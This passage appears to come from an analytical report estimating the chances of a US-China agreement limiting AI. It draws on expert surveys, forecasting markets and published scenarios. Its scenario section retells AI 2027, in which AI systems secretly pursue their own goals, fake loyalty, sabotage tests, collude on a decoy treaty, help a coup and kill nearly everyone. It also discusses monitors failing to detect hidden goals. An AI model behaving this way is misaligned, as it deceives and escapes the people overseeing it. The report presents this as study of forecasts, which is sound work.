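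The panel would suit such a question because many of its members take part repeatedly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast about AI's effect on society that they had made nine months earlier. This let the institute see how far they had changed their minds, which the Metaculus treaty questions do not show.

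Low probabilities are hard to collect reliably, even from a good panel. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2023 survey in which the institute asked about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. One of the panel's researchers replied that this was a problem of measuring very small probabilities, not of wording in general, and that LEAP includes tests for such effects. An AI treaty is less remote than extinction and has precedents in other fields, so the format should matter less, but it could still account for part of the difference between 2% and 8%.

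A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 50% by 2030 can therefore come from a group in which some experts consider a restriction almost certain by then and others think it will take decades.

### What specialists on China expected

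No one seems to have surveyed Chinese experts on how likely an agreement is, so the evidence is mostly remarks to journalists. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, described the mood after the Beijing meeting in May, but the experts were optimistic about a dialogue, not a limit on AI.

Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, was less hopeful before the September summit. He doubted that the two governments would agree on more than a statement of principles, though he thought they might share more information. He added that progress "might also need some accident or crisis", according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Most CFR respondents also expected an accident to make progress more likely.

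Western specialists were at least as doubtful. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". Ilaria Carrozza of the Peace Research Institute Oslo predicted that anyone expecting the US-China dialogue to produce a binding agreement would be disappointed, and she did not expect the two sides to agree on limiting the pace of AI, according to Son Dakika's Turkish news report *Uzmanlara göre ABD-Çin yapay zeka risklerinde bağlayıcı anlaşma beklenmiyor*.

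The outcome of the September summit was consistent with all three forecasts. But journalists had chosen whom to quote, and it is fairly safe to predict that one meeting will not produce a treaty. None of the three forecasts included a probability for later years.

### Wanting an agreement and expecting one

People often support an agreement they do not expect. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace of AI development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. A poll only on whether they wanted a slower pace would have missed those doubts. Someone can also expect a treaty and think it a mistake.

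Beyond support within each country, an agreement requires the two governments to trust each other and want the same limits. According to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Leia Wang, a scholar affiliated with the Carnegie Endowment, said that many Chinese firms agree AI needs regulation, but that the Chinese government sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert dominance. A Chinese expert could therefore sincerely support "an international agreement on AI" but oppose the cap an American supporter had in mind.

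Public forecasts can also be advocacy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that a US-China deal would not be hard and would amount to "a one-page document", while urging the two presidents to make one. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who opposed a slowdown, said it would be impossible to verify whether China was keeping its commitments. Either may be right, but both men's claims also supported the policies they wanted.

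Many studies of AI governance examine what governments should do, or which kind of cooperation is most promising. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, Henry and Shattuck report that experts at a University of Pennsylvania conference in October 2025 recommended starting where interests overlap most, such as in avoiding catastrophes. The experts expected confidence-building measures to have the best chance there, but the report doesn't indicate how good that chance is. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American public opinion, GovAI asked where cooperation was likely and found that Americans saw potential for it on some problems. But countries can cooperate, for example by sharing research, without agreeing to any limits.

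Finke proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they believe in and which remedies they find most promising. He expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority for now, but thinks the survey could reveal unexpected common ground. The survey would help negotiators work out what an agreement might contain. Estimating when one might arrive would also require asking both groups how likely the same defined agreement is by each of several dates.

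## Forecasts that depend on a catastrophe, a diplomatic thaw or fast AI progress

People who consider an AI agreement unlikely can often name an event that would change their minds, usually an AI disaster, better relations between Washington and Beijing, or AI progress fast enough to alarm both governments. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an agreement if such an event, or trigger, occurs. Few forecasters have published conditional forecasts about AI treaties. The most detailed related figures come from about 20 people who met for two days in 2023.

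### How triggers add up

To build an overall probability from triggers, a forecaster divides the future into scenarios that do not overlap and that together cover everything that could happen. The forecaster then multiplies the chance of each scenario by the chance of an agreement within it, and adds up the results. With a single trigger *T* and an agreement *A*, the sum is

P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*A* given *T*) + P(no *T*) × P(*A* given no *T*)

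The next table does this for a US-China limit on AI before 2031. All its numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Chance of the scenario | Chance of an agreement in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| No such accident, but a lasting thaw | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Neither | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 9% |

A forecaster with these views should go from 9% to about 25% when a serious accident happens. Another forecaster might see a 50% chance of an accident, and give an agreement a 10% chance after one and an 8% chance otherwise. That person would also start at 9% but would rise only to 10% after an accident. The two would have the same overall forecast despite disagreeing strongly about how much an accident changes the chance of an agreement.

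Five of the nine percentage points in the table come from the accident scenario, so if an agreement arrives, an accident has probably happened too. But three out of four accidents lead to no agreement. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that progress might need an accident or crisis, which does not imply that one would be enough.

An overall forecast also limits what a forecaster can consistently expect from a trigger. The accident scenario cannot contribute more than the total, so

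P(*A* given *T*) ≤ P(*A*) / P(*T*)

In the table, the limit is the 9% chance of an agreement divided by the 20% chance of an accident, or 45%. Someone who accepts both figures can't consistently give an agreement a 60% chance after an accident. The limit is only useful when the trigger is more likely than the agreement, because otherwise the ratio is at least 100%.

### The AI Pathways workshop

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held the 2023 AI Pathways workshop to find policies that would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Each team combined technical experts, policy experts and at least one of Metaculus' Pro Forecasters. On average, five or six people answered each question. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports their median answers and warns against treating them as fully authoritative.

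The Future of Life Institute, whose policy team helped design the scenarios, had recently called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. The participants may therefore have been more open to limits on AI than other experts. Even so, they gave only a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring both countries to be transparent about their large training runs.

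They also gave an 80% chance of a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030. To be consistent with their 16% forecast for the treaty, they could give it at most a 20% chance if such a catastrophe happened (16% divided by 80%), which is four points higher.

The effect is small because the definition of a moderate catastrophe is loose. Metaculus counted any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public, even if nobody died. The official could be a head of state, cabinet member or national security adviser. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in could qualify if one US cabinet member called it worrying and the question's judge accepted it as a disaster. The participants expected something of this kind, so the 16% already included most of its effect on a treaty.

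A much worse disaster could have a much larger effect. Participants gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030. Because that is smaller than the 16% chance of a treaty, their forecasts are consistent with any probability of a treaty if such a disaster happened.

The workshop did publish a conditional forecast for American policy, in which participants gave a 30% chance that by 2025 the United States would restrict the computing power used for training if a moderate catastrophe came first, and 10% if it did not. Their main reason was that a catastrophe could act as a "warning shot" that wins support for policies politicians currently consider too extreme. If a moderate catastrophe also tripled the chance of a treaty, the overall 16% chance would correspond to about 18% with a catastrophe and 6% without one.

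Some of the workshop's estimates are hard to reconcile. The median estimate was that four organisations would be at the forefront when transformative AI arrived, and the upper quartile was seven. On another question, participants gave a 51% chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront in 2030, and a 68% chance if the United States restricted computing power. The questions may have concerned different dates, but groups of five or six people can also produce such differences by chance. The number of developers matters for a treaty because more developers would mean more places to inspect.

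### A story about a pause treaty

The workshop's organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, two of which include international control of AI. In "Gatekeeper", a multinational non-governmental organisation runs the only superintelligent system and supports a global agreement that prevents anyone from building a rival. In "The Pause Perdures", no AI system is much more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, or perhaps GPT-5, because society has decided to stop there. In the other two scenarios, the human population falls sharply or goes extinct. Aldred gives no probability for any of the four.

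The group assigned to the pause scenario wrote a story about how a pause could happen. In the story, terrorists in 2026 use a model as capable as GPT-5 to hack emails and security cameras, and blackmail politicians in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Japan with a mix of real secrets and convincing fakes. Many politicians resign, several kill themselves, and the revelations lead to an assassination. After an Interpol task force discovers the campaign, the news coverage pushes governments towards a pause.

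The United States then leads the way to a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. China resists at first but gives in because it would otherwise lose access to the supply chain for AI chips. With support from Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, the US government requires chips that authorities can track and shut down remotely.

Besides a disaster, this story assumes that China is at least five years behind and has no model as good as GPT-4 when the pause begins. In May 2025, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post already described Chinese companies as close behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead in some respects. If China is that close, its government has less reason to accept a pause in return for chips.

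China may also want those chips less than the story assumes. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own. But he thought China was probably many years behind in that effort. If so, an offer of the best chips could still be tempting.

The scenario's cap on computation is 10,000 times the level above which the MIRI draft would ban training, and about 2,500 times the estimated computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. A limit on computation alone could not keep AI at the level of GPT-5, so the scenario also relies on social norms and domestic laws.

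The group suggested that other countries could instead contain China without a treaty and reach a similar outcome. Someone can therefore expect a disaster to produce a pause and still think a US-China agreement is unlikely.

### Disasters on Metaculus

More Metaculus users have forecast whether AI disasters will happen than how governments would respond to them. In January 2025, the median forecast from 135 users was a 75% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 (*Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*).

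The previous month, forecasters had given a 30% chance that the United States and China would be party to an AI treaty by 2035. Together, the two figures imply that if such a malfunction happens before 2032, the chance of such a treaty by 2035 is at most 40%, even if no treaty could happen without a malfunction.

But the 75% may be too high. The LEAP experts' answers in 2026 implied only about a 16% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Much of the difference could come from the financial thresholds, since a software failure might cost $1 billion without frightening any government. The 30% treaty forecast sets no limit on how likely a treaty would be if the more serious harm occurred, because 30% is more than 16%.

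Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) is about whether the policy response to such a disaster would be insufficient. The forecast probability that it would be was 75% when 23 people had answered, and 78% by August 2025, when 34 had.

The remaining 22% is the chance that governments respond sufficiently, which differs from the chance of a treaty because they could respond through national laws or sign a treaty that is too weak. Metaculus also plans to resolve the question on 1 July 2050, which would leave little more than six months to judge the response to a disaster in late 2049. Still, the forecast suggests that these users do not expect mass deaths to make governments act effectively.

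Metaculus users have also listed reasons for their forecasts without putting numbers on them. For *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, they cited disasters, American policy in general, and the opposition of Trump's adviser David Sacks to AI safety regulation. They listed nothing about China, probably because the organisation needs only three G7 countries. The list is therefore a poor guide to what would trigger a US-China agreement, which would depend as much on Chinese policy as on American policy.

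### Why a conditional probability is not an effect

An agreement may be more likely after an accident than without one even if the accident is not the cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that accidents have no effect on treaties. The chance of an accident is 40% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, and the chance of a treaty is 20% if progress is fast and 4% if it is slow.

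The chance of a treaty is still about 17% in futures with an accident and 10% in futures without one, because both accidents and treaties are more common when progress is fast. Someone who saw only these two figures could easily conclude that accidents cause treaties.

Aldred draws this kind of causal conclusion from the workshop's forecasts. Participants gave a 90% chance that AI agents would start to improve themselves by rewriting the software around their language models, but 67% if the United States restricted programs' access to such models. Aldred concluded that anyone worried about self-improvement could have a high impact by promoting the restriction. But a government that adopted it would probably be cautious in other ways too, which could account for some of the 23-point difference. If governments instead acted only once self-improvement was close, the restriction would look less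 effective than it was.

Someone who wants to know how far to raise a treaty forecast after an accident needs only the conditional probability, but someone deciding whether to work for better US-China relations in order to get a treaty needs to know how much better relations would change the chance of one. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees, sets of linked questions meant to identify which early events would be most informative about a later one. An early event can be very informative without causing the later one.

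### A thaw between Washington and Beijing

Only one published forecast seems to link an AI treaty to US-China relations, and it does so indirectly. Metaculus forecasters gave a treaty a 1% chance with a TikTok ban or forced sale and a 5% chance without one. They probably treated a ban as a sign of hostility rather than a direct obstacle to a treaty. But a forced sale can also be part of a bargain between the two governments, which would be a sign of better relations. A question about relations themselves, such as whether a trade truce would last until a given date, would have been more useful.

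Others have argued for a link without giving a probability. The article in the South China Morning Post, published just after the US and China agreed to large but temporary tariff cuts in May 2025, argued that if they could cooperate on trade, they should also cooperate on AI. It called on Trump and Xi to use the opportunity to negotiate a safety treaty.

For such a thaw to produce a treaty, the willingness to compromise on trade has to carry over to AI, where an agreement requires much more trust. A government can restore a tariff soon after the other side breaks a trade deal. But if it stops a training run while its rival secretly continues, it may not find out for months and may never catch up.

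Events over the following eighteen months suggest only a modest link between better relations and a substantive AI agreement. Relations improved enough for Trump and Xi to meet three times in 2026 and to agree on a dialogue and an incident channel. But the US government tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit. The day after the summit, Bessent said that American AI companies must keep their lead and that the understanding about military decisions had nothing to do with competition. His position suggests that the Trump administration can pursue better relations and the AI race at the same time. Eighteen months is short for a negotiation, so this is not strong evidence against a later treaty.

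The thaw may not last long enough either. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could threaten it. It also depends on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump praised his "very special relationship" with Xi, according to The Straits Times, but his term ends in January 2029. If Guest is right that talks take two to eight years, only about one negotiation in twenty would finish within two years. A treaty that depended on this relationship would have to be negotiated unusually quickly or survive a change of president.

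Better relations could even remove a reason for China to sign. In the workshop's scenario, China accepts the cap in exchange for access to chips, which works only if the United States has blocked that access until then. The newspaper article also relies on control of computing power, but proposes that the two countries exercise it on equal terms after a deal, replacing the American restrictions. If Washington lifted those restrictions earlier as a gesture of goodwill, it would have less to offer in the negotiations.

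### Whether fast AI progress helps

Rapid AI progress could hasten an agreement by making the danger visible. Officials can examine evidence from an AI that has broken into another company's computers, which makes it harder to dismiss than a warning about future systems. Leaders also have more reason to act if they expect dangerous AI during their own term rather than a successor's.

Bessent has made a mild version of this argument. In the speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries will have a greater need to work together on new kinds of risk as the technology advances. He was talking about managing risks and did not propose a limit.

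Progress can also make racing more attractive. If a few more months of work might bring a decisive economic or military advantage, the leading country gives up more by pausing than it would have before. In Shenzhen, Trump gave the size of the potential gains as his reason for rejecting limits on AI. He compared the technology's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

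Fear does not guarantee an agreement, because leaders may fear the other country more than AI. Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Someone who mainly feared losing control of AI could cite similar attacks as a reason for both countries to slow down. Fast progress would therefore help an agreement most if it produced incidents that neither government could blame on the other.

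Fast progress also leaves less time to reach an agreement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agreement is useful only if governments reach it before superintelligence arrives. With slow progress, they have twenty years and a 3% chance each year, or a 46% chance overall. With fast progress, alarm raises the yearly chance to 10%, but they have only three years, so the overall chance is 27%. To match the slow case, the yearly chance would have to rise to about 18%.

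In this example, fast progress triples the chance of an agreement within three years, from 9% to 27%, but lowers the chance that one ever comes in time. People who say short timelines help and people who say they hurt may both be right if they have different deadlines in mind. No forecaster seems to have published separate treaty probabilities for fast and slow progress, so it is unclear which effect forecasters expect to be larger.

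### Negotiations compared with AI timelines

Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives medians from two of its authors of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an automated coder, an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading developer. The median expert on the LEAP panel, surveyed in spring 2026, gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI is harder to reach than an automated coder, but that can hardly explain a gap of about twenty years.

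Metaculus forecasts point to a date near the earlier end. In August 2025, 332 forecasters expected superintelligence about 32 months after the first weakly general AI. In October 2026, forecasters expected weakly general AI to arrive in September 2027. Adding 32 months gives May 2030 for superintelligence. This estimate is rough because it combines two medians from different groups and dates.

The next table applies Guest's estimates, including his 40% chance of serious talks, to each of these dates. It again assumes that governments become alarmed on 1 January 2027. The last column halves his median of four years because a temporary agreement might take half as long.

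| Milestone | Median date | Signed before it, if talks take a median of four years | Signed before it, if talks take a median of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, earlier AI Futures forecast | Mid-2028 | 0.4% | 10% |
| Superintelligence, from two Metaculus forecasts | May 2030 | 14% | 36% |
| Automated coder, later AI Futures forecast | Mid-2030 | 15% | 36% |
| AGI, LEAP median expert | 2050 | 40% | 40% |

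For someone who accepts the LEAP date, the main uncertainty is whether governments will negotiate seriously at all. Someone who accepts the 2028 date has little reason to expect an ordinary treaty, and more reason to care about drafts and inspection methods that governments could have ready before they become alarmed.

The table uses each median as a fixed deadline, although the forecasters consider a later date as likely as an earlier one. An agreement could also still be useful after an automated coder arrives, since the coder would speed up AI research but might not be dangerous itself. For both reasons, 0.4% is too low an estimate of the chance that an agreement comes in time. But a later alarm would lower every figure except those for 2050.

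Governments could also sign a treaty early and let its limits apply later. The South China Morning Post article proposes a treaty that restricts AI development only when models come too close to posing a global threat. A network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge whether a model was safe. Governments that disagree about when AGI will arrive could still sign, since those that think AGI is ten years away would expect no restrictions before then.

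The hard part would be deciding when the limits begin. The country with the most advanced model would have the most to lose if a test found that model unsafe, so it would have the strongest motive to dispute the test.

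## Agreements in published scenarios of AI's future

A scenario is a detailed story about one way the future could go. It shows which steps its writers think an agreement would need and what could go wrong. Scenario writers seldom estimate how likely their scenarios are. Several well-known scenarios of AI's next few years include an agreement between the United States and China, but only one was meant as a forecast.

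### Treaties that superhuman systems write

*AI 2027* (2025) is a forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. The story has two endings. The United States and China conclude a treaty in both, but neither treaty slows AI down.

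The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. During 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems take over most of its research, and progress speeds up enormously. In August, American diplomats consider what an arms control treaty for AI might look like. Large data centres are hard to hide, and nuclear treaties offer a starting point, but the US government would rather extend its lead. China has only about 10% of the world's AI computing power, against 70% for American companies. It wants a treaty, but its approaches to US diplomats produce no agreement.

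In October, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. A committee of company and government officials then votes 6–4 on what to do with Agent-4, with a different side winning in each of the scenario's two endings.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds a more powerful successor to serve its own goals. In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause treaty, because he fears both American dominance and AI systems that nobody controls. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

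In the race ending of AI 2027, the United States and China sign a treaty in 2029, after both have amassed AI-designed weapons. They agree to stop the build-up and to replace their AI systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which is meant to help both countries flourish. The replacement takes place under international monitoring. But the American and Chinese systems that designed Consensus-1 have secretly made it serve their own goals, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

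In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down, a decision the United States makes without a treaty. By December 2027, DeepCent has caught up. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. The engineers think verification could work, but neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the technology enough, so they do nothing. In February 2028, OpenBrain's AI system presents a deal as one of three options, and the president decides to try to win instead.

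A summit in June 2028 fails too. The Americans say that China's system, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be loyal, and they propose tests. China runs the tests and DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans suspect it of sabotaging the tests.

In July, DeepCent-2 secretly admits to its American counterpart, Safer-4, that it doesn't care about China. The two systems divide up the resources of outer space and draft a "decoy" treaty for the public. Under this treaty, both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, whose first priority is to enforce the deal. Safer-4 reports everything to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. The treaty holds, but around 2030 the AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government in a coup they have planned for years.

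In *AI 2027*, every human attempt to negotiate a limit on AI fails, and a treaty comes only once superhuman systems propose the terms. A forecasting question about whether the United States and China will sign an AI treaty before 2030 could still resolve Yes in either of the scenario's two endings, including the one in which almost everyone is dead a year later.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they aimed for accuracy and call the scenario their best guess, but also one of many possible futures. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control, and concede that it relies on optimistic assumptions about how easily AI systems can be made trustworthy. They give no probability for either ending. Their choice not to predict a negotiated pause is still informative, because they had feedback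 from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises to draw on.

### A treaty as a recommendation

In July 2026, the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a much more successful agreement. *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the group considers it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote the earlier scenario, said the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

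In *Executive summary*, the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1 lays out the steps of an international agreement. Each country first declares its computing infrastructure. All countries then pause the training of new models, probably by restricting their chips to running existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules that require the leading companies to publish their algorithms and give access to their models. The pause cannot last too long, because the risk that someone will secretly develop superintelligence grows over time.

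The plan deters the United States and China from cheating by giving each the means to disable the other's computing power. This is called mutually assured compute destruction. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada.

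Forethought, a research organisation, explains why the plan needs such a drastic safeguard. If the deal collapsed, the computing power built up in the meantime could fuel a much faster burst of AI progress than would have happened without a deal. Someone who thinks AI is 99% likely to cause extinction without a deal has little to lose by taking that chance. But if that risk is only 10%, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have kept progress gradual, a deal that collapsed could be far worse than no deal.

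Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the safeguard of building data centres to be vulnerable could tempt a government to seize or destroy them, or to act hastily during a false alarm. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land rather than as countries with their own interests.

A reader who commented on the group's announcement doubted the plan's apparent assumption that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can manage only together with China. The reader added that a government convinced of the danger would probably take over the AI companies, an option the plan leaves out. Government control would still allow a treaty, and might make one easier to enforce, but it would change who had to agree to the plan's rules on sharing research.

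*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that almost everyone could find the plan politically acceptable, but it expresses less than full confidence in this and discusses possible early failures, including a collapse of the first treaty. The scenario's existence should therefore hardly raise anyone's forecast of an agreement. People who had predicted that governments would refuse a pause have now described how governments could accept one, but they don't claim that this will happen.

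### Matching laws after a wave of cyberattacks

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, describes a scenario in which governments act without a treaty. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI quickly automates AI research or progress levels off, and whether one developer dominates or many compete.

In the "Plateau" scenario, progress stalls by late 2026, and governments no longer expect AI to give them a decisive military edge. One ending, "Decentralised mayhem", begins with an unexpected breakthrough in 2027. An American company then releases a similarly capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In December, a research group removes the model's safeguards. Criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. Relations between the major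 powers are deteriorating by the first half of 2028, but the United States, the EU and China still rush through matching laws against openly publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

These laws would satisfy almost none of the forecasting questions about treaties, because each government can repeal its own. Governments give up little by adopting them, since companies can still train larger models and keep them private. The laws also need little verification, because anyone can see a published model. CFG's story suggests that rival governments could still restrict AI in parallel if each wanted the restriction for its own protection.

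CFG chose the scenarios partly to provoke thought and to help officials test their policies against different futures. It calls them plausible but does not rank them. "Plateau" assumes that AI progress stalls, but AI developers were reporting faster progress in 2026. Even without a stall, cyberattacks could lead to matching laws, as they do in the scenario.

### A lead instead of a treaty

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, describes two scenarios, neither of which contains a treaty. In the one it recommends, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. By 2028 the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States fails to act and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic gives no probability for either scenario and uses them to argue for a policy.

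Anthropic supports talks with China on AI safety, but argues that they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing, whereas in a close race both governments would hesitate to restrict their own companies. MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart had earlier raised the possibility, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), that a lead could make an agreement unnecessary. They point out that if export controls and strong security preserved that lead, the US government could control frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while.

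But a lead that gives China a reason to sign is also a reason for the United States to refuse. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American president turns down a pause because his country is ahead. OpenBrain is only about three months ahead at that point, though, and a country with a two-year lead could pause with less risk of being overtaken. The United States never gives anything up in Anthropic's preferred scenario, so the scenario doesn't show whether it would agree to pause with that lead.

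Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument, since the measures it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors.

### What the scenarios share

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2040* | CFG, "Decentralised mayhem" | Anthropic, both scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2029 | July 2028 | Before 2030 | First half of 2028 | No agreement |
| Trigger | Arms build-up | Arms build-up and public unease | Prospect of superintelligence | Wave of cyberattacks | – |
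| Who agrees | US and China, on terms proposed by their AI systems | Same | US and China, followed by other countries | US, EU and China, through separate laws | – |
| What it limits | Weapons, and which AI the two countries run | Which AI the chips can run | Pace of AI development | Open publication of large models | – |
| Verification | International monitoring of the replacement | Monitoring, and chips that reveal tampering | Declared computing power, open research, power to disable the rival's chips | None described | – |
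| Does it hold? | Until the joint AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 | Yes, but China's government falls around 2030 | Yes, until 2040 | Left open | – |
| Purpose | Forecast | Forecast of a more hopeful path | Recommendation | Policy exercise | Argument for a policy |

All four agreements involve the United States and China and arrive between 2028 and 2030, when AI has already become dangerous or is about to. Most depend on a frightening event and on verification that works.

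The similarities are weaker evidence than they look because the scenarios are not independent. Three of the five columns come from the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the 2025 scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that some of his work also went into the 2026 plan. CFG consulted its own outside experts but also gathered informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

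### Whether a shock is enough

In CFG's story, matching laws follow the first attacks by about half a year, and the pause story from the AI Pathways workshop also begins with a disaster. Events in 2026 offer a limited test of the assumption that disasters lead to agreements. After the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents with rogue AI, the Center for American Progress argued that the two governments urgently needed to discuss losing control of their systems, but neither autumn summit produced a written limit on AI.

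A visible incident was therefore enough for talks but not for an agreement. The attacks in CFG's scenario do far more damage than anything reported in 2026, so a stronger shock could still produce a stronger response. But the 2026 experience counts against forecasts in which the first alarming incident leads straight to an agreement. It is closer to the leak in *AI 2027*, which leads to summits and demands for a pause while the American government keeps competing.

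### Whether verification would be ready

Scher and Thiergart reviewed how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They concluded that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, if both governments are strongly committed and allow access. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, which would show where the chips are but not what they compute.

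Checking that nobody is using known chips for a large training run is harder. One method is to have inspectors repeat part of a data centre's declared work, but that requires a computing facility both countries trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Another is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips, so that they can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology. A third is to attach a secure processor to each chip to monitor its work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version could be ready in less than two years, and engineers could add it to existing chips. Most of the other methods need years of research.

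If engineers began work on that processor in January 2027 and took the full two years, they would finish at the end of 2028. In the slowdown ending, the treaty comes in July 2028 and purpose-built chips follow soon after. That pace is possible in the story because superhuman AI systems do the engineering. Without such systems, an agreement would probably have to rely on cruder checks or come later.

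In the race ending, the monitored replacement goes ahead as agreed, but monitors cannot tell that Consensus-1 has goals its human owners never approved. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about real inspections, writing that even if a country could prove which model it was running, the science of testing models may be too immature to establish many of the properties that matter. An agreement that requires AI systems to be safe depends on solving this problem, unlike one that only limits the amount of computation.

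### Why detail makes a story less likely

Details make a scenario easier to believe, because each event seems to follow naturally from the one before. But every added event also has to happen, so it can only lower the scenario's probability. Believing that the longer version of a scenario is more likely than the shorter one is called the conjunction fallacy.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this mistake among professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would both happen that year. The second group gave a higher probability on average, 0.47% against 0.14%, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

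The slowdown ending can be broken into steps in the same way. Each of the following invented probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. Superintelligence arrives by mid-2028: 40%
2. The United States has by then slowed down long enough to make its own system trustworthy: 70%
3. China's system is secretly disloyal: 70%
4. The two systems negotiate behind Beijing's back: 70%
5. Both governments accept the resulting treaty: 70%
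6. Both replace their chips as agreed: 70%

0.40 × 0.70⁵ ≈ 0.07

The chance that all six steps happen is about 7%, even though five of them are individually likely. Adding a seventh step with a 70% chance would reduce the total to under 5%. The 40% for the first step may be too high. When *AI 2027* came out, co-author Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone than superintelligence, was 2030.

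The 7% is the chance of a treaty by this route alone, and other routes would add to the total. A forecaster who had already allowed for this route should not change that total after reading a vivid account of it. One who had overlooked it should raise the forecast, but only by about the route's own probability. A scenario can also give forecasters reason to lower the forecast by revealing an obstacle they had overlooked, such as a president who sees no reason to stop while his country is winning.

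## Agreements in wargames and tabletop exercises

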